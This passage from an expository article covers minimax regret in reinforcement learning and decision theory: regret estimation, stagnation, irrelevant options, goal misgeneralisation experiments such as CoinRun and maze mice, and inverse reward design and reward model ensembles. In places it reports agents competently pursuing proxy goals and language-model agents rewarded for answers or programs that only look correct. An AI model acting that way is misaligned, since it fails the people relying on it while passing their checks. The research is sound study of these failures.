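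Using PAIRED's antagonist in place of an optimal policy takes less computation, but it can miss hard levels. If a level is solvable but neither agent has learned to solve it, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for proposing it again. Another common estimate, which uses the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level, has the same weakness.

Luck can instead make these estimates too high. Suppose a level gives a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The best expected return is 0.5, but the highest observed return will soon be 1. The estimated regret is then 0.5, although no policy could do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimation "a fundamental challenge" for these methods.

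Overestimating the best return can also bring back the problem with site D. If the company wrongly believed some policy could earn 0 there, every policy would have an estimated regret of 500 at D, and minimax regret would not distinguish between the policies either.

*No Regrets* (2024) used a simulated navigation task to test how much regret estimates matter. When the program drew only solvable levels and scored each by how often the agent failed, which is close to true regret, the agent did well. The paper concludes that poor estimates had limited earlier methods. When the program could also draw unsolvable levels, the same score favoured them and the agent did badly.

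*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating regret from promising positions that the agent reached but did not reliably exploit. Suppose an agent expects to earn 0.3 from the start of a maze. On one attempt it happens to pick up a key and open a door, and from there it expects 0.9. If the maze has no randomness, another policy could repeat those moves every time. Ignoring discounting, the best return is therefore at least 0.9 and the regret at least 0.6.

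This reasoning holds only if the agent's expectations are accurate. An agent that is too optimistic could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This may also exclude some levels that are solvable but very hard. In mazes where the agent needed a key, a method that stores and replays high-scoring levels did very badly with the two older estimates it was tested with, but it outperformed all the other existing methods when it used the new estimate.

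### When training stops helping

Training can go wrong even when the regrets are exact. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an agent that trains on two kinds of maze. One is a T-shaped corridor with the goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, and earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for choosing the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy that always went to the correct end would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and training can't lower it. The other kind is an ordinary maze, which the agent can learn to solve for a reward of 0.9.

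The regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, even if the agent always fails. Once the agent has learned to guess in the T-shaped mazes, an adversary that maximises regret proposes only those mazes. The agent then stops improving on ordinary mazes, and a policy that fails all of them still satisfies the minimax regret rule.

Likewise, in the delivery example, a badly tuned version of Careful that earned 60 at site B instead of 70 would still have a largest regret of 20, at site A, so the rule would rank the two versions equally.

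Beukman and colleagues address this by applying the rule repeatedly. They first find a minimax regret policy, then fix its behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the adversary proposed. Next they remove those levels and minimise the largest regret over the rest, changing only what the agent does in situations not yet fixed. They repeat this until no levels remain. They prove that no round raises the largest regret, either overall or on the remaining levels.

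In one experiment, an agent had to find the correct lever among 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and earned 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest it had to guess, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Agents trained with the standard regret method and with the refined one both guessed correctly about 1.5% of the time, as expected by chance. When the answer was visible, the agent trained with the refined method succeeded every time, while the other failed because it had hardly trained on such levels.

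Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they say it has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well on every level. They also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates can make stagnation less severe, so it may become more common as the estimates improve. Their algorithm requires information about which situations could arise on the earlier levels, and this may be impractical to obtain outside small simulations.

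### Regret in supervised learning

Noise causes a similar problem for predictive models. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares minimising a model's largest error over a set of possible test distributions with minimising its largest regret. Here regret is the gap between a model's error and the lowest error any model under consideration could achieve on the same distribution.

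One of their examples amounts to forecasting a coin toss. The coin's chance of heads, μ, is somewhere between ½ and 1, and the forecaster must choose one number f for every coin. The expected squared error is

$$(f-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The second term is noise that no forecast can remove, and it is largest for a fair coin. Minimising the largest error therefore gives f = ½, the best forecast for the fair coin. If the coin always lands heads, this forecast has a regret of ¼. Regret leaves out the noise, so minimising the largest regret gives f = ¾, whose regret is never more than 1/16.

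Agarwal and Zhang also bound the regret of a model trained on n examples. Let B be the largest factor by which any kind of example can become more common in testing than in training. The model's largest regret then exceeds its smallest possible value by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, so if B doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four times as much data. The bound doesn't cover examples that could never appear in training.

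They give a counterexample in which the worst-case rule seems to choose better:

| Error | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, although model 3 is almost as good on the first distribution and much better on the second. This happens because model 1 has zero error on the first distribution, which gives both other models a large regret there. Without model 1, the largest regret would be 0.5 for model 2 and 0.01 for model 3, and the rule would select model 3.

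### Options that nobody takes

This dependence on rejected options is the classical objection to minimax regret. Suppose an engineer offers the company a fourth policy, Ramp, for the original three sites. It handles wet ramps very well and everything else badly.

| Policy | Return at A, B and C | Largest regret without Ramp | Largest regret with Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100, 60, −400 | 450 | 510 |
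| Careful | 80, 70, 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Halt | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Ramp | −100, −100, 110 | – | 200 |

Adding Ramp moves the company's choice from Careful to Halt, even though the company doesn't choose Ramp. Ramp raises the best return at C from 50 to 110, which adds 60 points to every other policy's regret there. Careful's largest regret is now at C instead of A. Under the worst-case rule or the averaging rule, adding a policy that isn't chosen can't change the choice, because each policy is scored without reference to the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) draws the same contrast.

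Comparing policies two at a time by largest regret can produce a cycle. Suppose three policies earn (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) in three environments. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

The dependence also lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding one suitable option can make the rule select any existing option that is the sole best in some scenario. For example, a supplier who wanted the company to use Fast could submit a policy that supposedly earns 1,000 at A and −900 at B and C. The largest regret would then be 900 for Fast, 920 for Careful, 950 for Halt and 970 for the new policy, so the rule would select Fast. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start.

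Savage devoted a section of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to the rule's failure to produce a simple ordering. In a 1971 preface to the second edition (1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics and favoured personal probabilities instead.

Defenders reply that the dependence is limited. A new option can change the choice between existing ones only if it beats all of them in at least one environment. If Ramp earned 50 or less at C, the company would still choose Careful. The economist Jörg Stoye made this weaker condition one of the axioms that characterise minimax regret, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts it too.

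People's choices can be less stable than those made by minimax regret. In *Maximin Safety*, Gulko and Leung (2015) describe an experiment in which 36% of people offered six dollars or a good pen took the pen. When another group was also offered an unattractive pen, 46% took the good one. Under minimax regret, adding an option that is worse than another in every environment can't change the choice, because it never raises the best return in any environment.

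A defender can also argue that Ramp is relevant because it shows that a return of 110 is possible at C, so Careful falls further short there than the company thought. But the returns of Careful and Halt have not changed, so a company that cares only about those returns has no reason to change its choice.

Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each policy with the median return in each environment instead of the best. In the delivery example, this selects Careful whether or not Ramp is available. A single extreme option affects the median less, although someone who could add several options might still shift it. They also prove that, with three or more options, a continuous rule based only on regrets can completely avoid depending on which other options are available only if it is equivalent to averaging under some fixed probabilities. A designer who uses regret to avoid stating probabilities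 therefore can't completely remove this dependence.

Fixing the comparison set in advance makes manipulation harder. In reinforcement learning, designers usually compare the agent with the best of all the policies it could follow, so a supplier can't add another policy to the set. But if the company fitted the robot with better tyres, the best return on a wet ramp could rise. That could change the choice between two policies even if neither uses the tyres.

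## How the rule affects the goal an agent learns

A company choosing between Fast, Careful and Halt knows what each policy does. But the designers of a trained agent mostly know how it behaved in training, and that behaviour may fit more than one goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The risk depends partly on whether training aims to maximise average return or minimise the largest regret.

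### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles. The reward function was correct, since agents earned reward only for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

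An agent that fell into every pit would also have failed, but because it was incompetent. Langosco and colleagues consider a competent agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad results.

Success rates alone can fail to show that an agent learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline that just moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

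More varied training levels reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. A mouse trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues spread the training cheese over a larger region, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

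### Environments that separate two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask which training objectives allow this kind of failure. They start by classifying environments.

Suppose the delivery company trains a robot in simulated buildings, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing a parcel to the reception desk. The desk is usually beside the main entrance, so "drive to the entrance" is a proxy goal. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal more than some amount C below the best possible. A building with its desk at the back is distinguishing, because a robot that parks at the entrance gets 0 instead of 1.

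The definition uses "at least one" because a robot with the wrong goal may still succeed by luck, for example if it passes the desk on its way to the entrance. Training in a distinguishing building penalises some ways of pursuing the proxy goal, but not necessarily all of them. Training in a non-distinguishing building never penalises a robot for pursuing the proxy goal as well as possible.

Let α be the share of distinguishing environments in training and β their share in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the change from training to deployment a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift if β is larger than α. The shift is dangerous when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

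### What a good average allows

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose score is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem covers averaging. If α is no larger than ε, some policy scores within ε of the best in training but pursues the proxy goal as well as possible in deployment, where its average return is more than βC below the best.

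The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal everywhere, so it loses nothing in non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in each distinguishing one. If $p_e$ is the probability of environment e in training, its average shortfall is

$$\sum_e p_e\,[R^*(e) - R(\pi,e)] \ \le\ (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 \ =\ \alpha \ \le\ \varepsilon$$

In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of environments, which gives the shortfall of more than βC.

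Suppose the desk is away from the entrance in 1% of the simulated buildings and 90% of the real ones, and the training tolerance is 2%.

| Robot | Average return in training | Largest regret | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the desk and never fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the desk but fails 2% of the time in every building | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Goes to the entrance and never fails | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |

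All three robots score within 0.02 of the best average in training, and the robot with the wrong goal scores higher than the slightly clumsy robot with the right one. The theorem shows only that training could produce the third robot. How likely that is depends on what the learning algorithm learns easily.

Averaging would not have this weakness if training were exact. The robot can see where the desk is, so going to the desk in the rare buildings doesn't worsen its performance in the others, and the policy with the highest average does the right thing in both. But if training has a tolerance of ε, the average shortfall in distinguishing environments can be as high as ε/α, where α is their share. At a share of 1%, a tolerance of 0.02 allows complete failure in them. To limit their average shortfall to 0.02, the designers would need a tolerance of 0.0002.

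### What low regret guarantees

The second theorem covers minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mix of environments from the set used in training.

The robot sees the whole building, so one policy can be the best in every environment, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within the tolerance therefore has a regret of at most ε in every environment, so its average regret is also at most ε, however the environments are weighted. The robot that goes to the entrance has a regret of 1 in some buildings, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes it. Any robot that meets this tolerance averages at least 0.98 in deployment.

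Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy stays within ε of the best under every possible mix of environments, its largest regret must be within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, since one possible mix consists entirely of the environment where its regret is largest.

Both theorems use the same ε, but keeping regret within ε in every building is a much stricter requirement than coming within ε of the best average. A robot with a regret of at most 0.02 in every building is also within 0.02 of the best average, but the reverse isn't true. The comparison therefore assumes that regret-based training has solved a harder problem. It doesn't show that the same amount of computing would achieve the same tolerance under both rules.

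The theorem also assumes that the adversary always finds the environments with the highest regret. If the adversary may fall short of the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. With a tolerance ε of 0.02 and an adversary that may fall short by 0.05, the robot averages at least 0.93. But an adversary that never finds a building with its desk at the back falls short by 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the robot's regret.

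Extra loss is also possible when the agent can't see which environment it is in, as in the original delivery example. The lowest achievable maximum regret there is 20. If every robot ends up at site A, Careful earns 20 points less than Fast, even though it satisfies the regret rule exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most this maximum regret minus the unavoidable average regret in deployment, here 20 − 0 = 20. They suggest using the repeated regret rule from Beukman and colleagues to reduce the problem.

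### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks to see how far real training falls short of the theory. Each maze was 13 by 13 cells with random walls, and the mouse could see the whole maze.

| Task | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese placed at random |
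| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, keys are so scarce in the ordinary levels that a mouse valuing them for their own sake would often behave sensibly, but in the distinguishing levels it would waste time collecting keys it could never use. The labels are approximate in all three tasks because walls sometimes block the way to the cheese or the chests.

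The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. For averaging, they used domain randomisation, which draws new levels at random throughout training. For regret, they used prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Prioritised level replay runs the agent on random levels to estimate their regret, stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

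Both methods require an estimate of the best possible return on each level. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level, and the other calculated the best return exactly. In Keys and Chests, the exact calculation meant comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. This approach would be impractical for most larger tasks.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

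Agents trained with averaging pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, the mice still reached the corner or the dish, so they were competent but had learned the wrong goal.

The regret methods usually worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at 1%, and some did at even lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the weakest combination overall. In nearly every case, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have.

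At the lowest shares, training included very few distinguishing levels. A run of 200 million steps with averaging covers roughly 1.6 million levels, so if 0.001% of them are distinguishing, the agent sees about 16. A replay method can train on such a level repeatedly, and ACCEL can make similar copies, but both first have to encounter one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

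The regret methods took about twice as long to run, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained by averaging gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training lowers the tolerance. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of averaging did not match what most regret methods achieved within 200 million.

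The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to these tasks. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When both appeared once, even averaging was fairly robust at small shares. Adding copies of the dish's position made averaging worse but had little effect on the regret methods. Langosco and colleagues' earlier finding that 2% was enough in CoinRun is compatible with these thresholds, since CoinRun is a different game.

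The regret methods did not prevent every failure either. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one agent from each setting in a single maze, placing the cheese in each possible position in turn. Some agents that did well overall still failed at particular positions. A good average over distinguishing levels can therefore hide failures on some of those levels.

### When biased estimates favour the wrong levels

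In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than averaging. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. A regret estimate based on the agent's highest return so far is therefore too low, and the adversary tends not to select these levels.

ACCEL did even worse than simple replay with the same regret estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think errors in the estimates hurt ACCEL more because it has greater freedom to change levels. ACCEL performed well on the same task with exact regret, so the estimates caused the failure. Mead and colleagues proposed a regret estimate that addresses a similar weakness.

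### Why the worst-case rule does not protect the goal

If the set includes a maze with the cheese walled in, the worst-case rule does not correct an agent that ignores the cheese, even though that agent earns very little in distinguishing levels. Every policy does equally badly in such a maze, as at site D, so a mouse that always runs to the corner satisfies the rule as well as one that finds the cheese whenever it can.

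Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case rule gives no incentive to earn more in any level than the best possible return in the hardest one. If that return is 0.3, a policy that earns 0.3 in every level is still optimal under the rule, even if a return of 1 is possible in other levels.

They also trained agents this way, with an adversary that looked for levels with low returns. For most training distributions of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from. Because these agents weren't competent, the evidence that the worst-case rule permits a competent agent with the wrong goal comes from the proof, not from this experiment.

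Removing unsolvable mazes would change the result. A solvable maze in Cheese in the Corner has a best return of at least 0.88, given the discount factor and the longest possible route. To achieve the best worst-case return over these mazes, a mouse would have to reach the cheese at least 88% of the time in every one. If every environment has the same best return, the worst-case rule and minimax regret choose the same policy. When best returns differ widely, a policy can achieve the best worst-case return without pursuing the intended goal.

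### Environments that training can reach

The minimax regret guarantee depends on being able to train in distinguishing environments. The designers don't have to know the proxy goal or label the environments, because the adversary looks only for high regret. But the simulator must be able to produce a building with its desk at the back. If it always places the desk beside the entrance, both goals earn the same return in every environment, and none of the rules can separate them.

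According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training that does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new environments. For cases where designers can't create environments that distinguish the goals before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues, whose agent can ask an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent must notice that the situation is unfamiliar, and each question takes up the expert's time.

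The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing environments, where designers may have checked it least. Suppose the simulator mistakenly rewards the robot for reaching the entrance even when the desk is at the back. A robot that goes to the desk then has high regret under the simulator's reward, so an adversary would keep proposing those buildings until the robot learned to go to the entrance, and regret-based training would strengthen the wrong goal. A learned reward function can cause similar trouble. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that low average error in the reward can still lead to a policy with high regret.

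Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare environments with high regret. Finding more of these environments wouldn't make the reward correct.

### Why an agent may learn the simpler goal first

The theorem about averaging shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but doesn't explain why training so often leads to the proxy goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the mouse first moved up and left at random. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each sudden drop in regret came with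 a rise in a measure of the policy's complexity.

Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs regret against complexity. Here regret means the average over training levels. The learner prefers the simpler policy until the number of training episodes reaches n*, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in average regret}}$$

Suppose the difference in complexity is 10. If going to the corner has an average regret 0.1 higher than that of going to the cheese, the switch comes after about 650 episodes. If distinguishing levels become ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to 0.01 and the switch comes after about 9,100. An adversary that shows the agent more distinguishing levels would increase the difference in regret, so the switch should come sooner. Elliott and colleagues note that nobody has worked out exactly how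 this idealised learner relates to ordinary neural network training, so the formula can't predict how many episodes a real agent will need.

The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained copies of them on a second object. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects, many of which the agents had never seen. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

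Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If both target objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. An earlier proxy goal may therefore still influence the agent if designers add distinguishing environments only late in training. The experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether regret-based training would remove such a goal.

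It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Designers don't need to make this prediction if an adversary searches for regret.

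### Separate requirements for rare situations

If designers can name the rare situations, a simpler option is to set a separate standard for each one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, discuss a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. One model might predict ordinary driving slightly better than another but respond much worse to rare hazards. Its average score could be higher because the hazards hardly affect the average.

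One proposal is to set a collection of requirements, each with its own test situations, loss function and acceptable limit, and to minimise the probability that the model breaks a randomly drawn requirement. This resembles a chance constraint, but the probability is over requirements instead of environments. For example, once a self-driving car drives well enough on ordinary roads, further improvement there can't make up for failing a requirement about hazards.

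This approach requires designers to think of the hazards, whereas regret-based training requires a simulator that can produce them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore recommend testing on requirements that the model didn't train on. They measure a failure by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, with losses and limits between 0 and 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a model does on the full range of requirements than on its training requirements. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many examples with this method, but only about four times as many with another method they give. Neither method tests for a hazard that isn't covered by any of the possible requirements.

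### From mazes to language-model agents

The maze experiments are small, and no one appears to have replicated them independently yet or tested regret-based training against goal misgeneralisation in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

Some examples of this failure have appeared without researchers setting out to create them. Shah told Maximilian Kaufmann that two of the examples in the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues had needed no coaxing, including one involving the language model InstructGPT. Another example, a grid world with monsters, had taken quite a lot of adjustment to produce clean results. The designed examples show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

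*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training language-model agents on feedback may reward answers that only look correct, and that a small difference in goals can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to score each reasoning step as well as the final answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where people can check individual steps. This evidence doesn't show that such scoring would detect an agent that takes reasonable steps towards the wrong goal over a long task.

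Regret-based training would face a related difficulty with these agents. For a coding agent, a distinguishing environment might be a task where a program passes all the supplied tests but doesn't do what the user wanted. An adversary could search for such tasks, but the reward would have to penalize the faulty program. If the reward came only from the supplied tests, the faulty program would have no measured regret, and the adversary would gain nothing by choosing the task.

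## When the reward function itself is uncertain

If the reception desk is beside the entrance in every training building, the robot gets no evidence about which of the two it should drive to, however long it trains there. Designers can then treat the reward function as another unknown. Each candidate environment specifies a reward function as well as how the world responds, and designers can again average over the candidates, plan for the worst one or minimise the largest regret.

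### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. After deployment the robot encounters lava, which her function does not penalise. A robot that optimises the function as written will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

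Their method treats the written function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environments she had in mind. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible true reward functions and give each a prior probability. Each is a set of weights on features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses.
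2. For each function Alice could have written, work out how a robot maximising it would behave in the training environment.
3. For each possible true function, calculate how likely Alice was to write the one she did.
4. Use Bayes' rule to obtain a posterior over the true functions.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward function and $w^*$ is the true one. $\phi(\tilde w)$ lists the average feature counts when a robot follows the written function in training. A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer.

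Suppose Alice could write either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass". If she dislikes grass, the first leads to behaviour worth 10 to her and the second to behaviour worth 8. At β = 1 she would write "prefer dirt" 88% of the time. If her tastes were reversed, she would write it 12% of the time. Seeing "prefer dirt" therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 7.4.

The same calculation gives the robot no information about lava. The training environment has none, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every route. Alice was just as likely to write her function if lava is deadly as if it is harmless, so the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The robot therefore has reason to trust the function about grass but not about lava.

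### Crossing unfamiliar ground or going round it

Suppose a direct route has a penalty of 5 and crosses one cell of unfamiliar ground, while a detour has a penalty of 9. The unfamiliar cell adds no penalty if it is harmless and 100 if it is lava. If the posterior probability of lava is 1%, the direct route has an expected penalty of 6, so a robot that averages over reward functions takes it. A robot that was certain the cell added a penalty of 1 would behave the same way. The averaging robot would take the detour if the probability were above 4%, so its choice depends on the prior.

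A robot that plans for the worst candidate reward function takes the detour even if the reward function that favours it has only a 1% probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this rule by having the robot draw reward functions from the posterior and pick the route that does best under the least favourable draw. With too few draws, the robot can miss a rare possibility. If reward functions that penalize the ground as lava have a 5% posterior probability, ten draws will miss them 60% of the time.

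The robot can take the minimum once for the whole route or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious because, like a rectangular uncertainty set, it can combine worst cases that never occur together. But the step-by-step version was also much more reliable in the paper's preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the whole-route version needs a single draw to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain.

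The main tests used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava added in testing. When each terrain had its own indicator, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for everything in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot could head for the lava as if it were the target, while the cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors identified.

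In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided the lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When her reward relied on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target, all the methods did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

The robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would also avoid.

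### Why a worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same number to the reward of every option doesn't change which option is better, or by how much. But it can change the worst case. Suppose reward functions X and Y are both plausible:

| Option | X | Y | Y plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Detour | 4 | 5 | 15 |

If the candidate reward functions are X and Y, the lowest reward is 2 for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so the worst-case rule selects the detour. If Y is replaced with "Y plus 10", the lowest reward is 10 for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so the rule selects the direct route. Y and "Y plus 10" express the same preferences, so the worst-case choice depends on an arbitrary constant. Averaging and minimax regret select the direct route in both cases.

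Designers can remove the arbitrary constant by choosing a reference option and setting its reward to zero under every candidate reward function. Under the worst-case rule, the robot then chooses another option over the reference only if it is better under every candidate. If the detour is better under some candidates and the direct route is better under others, the robot takes whichever route is the reference.

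Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. A very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is if the reference is its starting position, and to repeat what it did in training if the reference is the average features of its training routes. The third reference reflects how much reward is available across all routes under each candidate reward function. The training routes worked best, probably because similar routes were still available on the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

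Choosing a reference point does not determine the scale of the rewards. Tripling every reward under Y also leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but makes both averaging and minimax regret switch from the direct route to the detour.

### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models often learn the reward function from people's choices. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

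$$\Pr(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This training is underspecified too, so several reward models trained on the same comparisons can score unusual answers differently. Their rewards can also differ by any constant for each prompt, so the reference-point problem arises again. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that this makes the minimum across models meaningless, and they train each model so that the two rewards in a pair sum to roughly zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the average reward for each prompt to zero before taking the minimum.

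*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, and used a much larger model in place of human judgement. When the program picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, searching through more answers eventually made the results worse under the mean, but not under the other two rules. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original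 model.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less reason to use the minimum, which did worse overall than averaging. Averaging was usually the best method or close to it. How the reward models differed from each other mattered more than the choice between averaging and the minimum. On a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by an average of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

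Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the three rules:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

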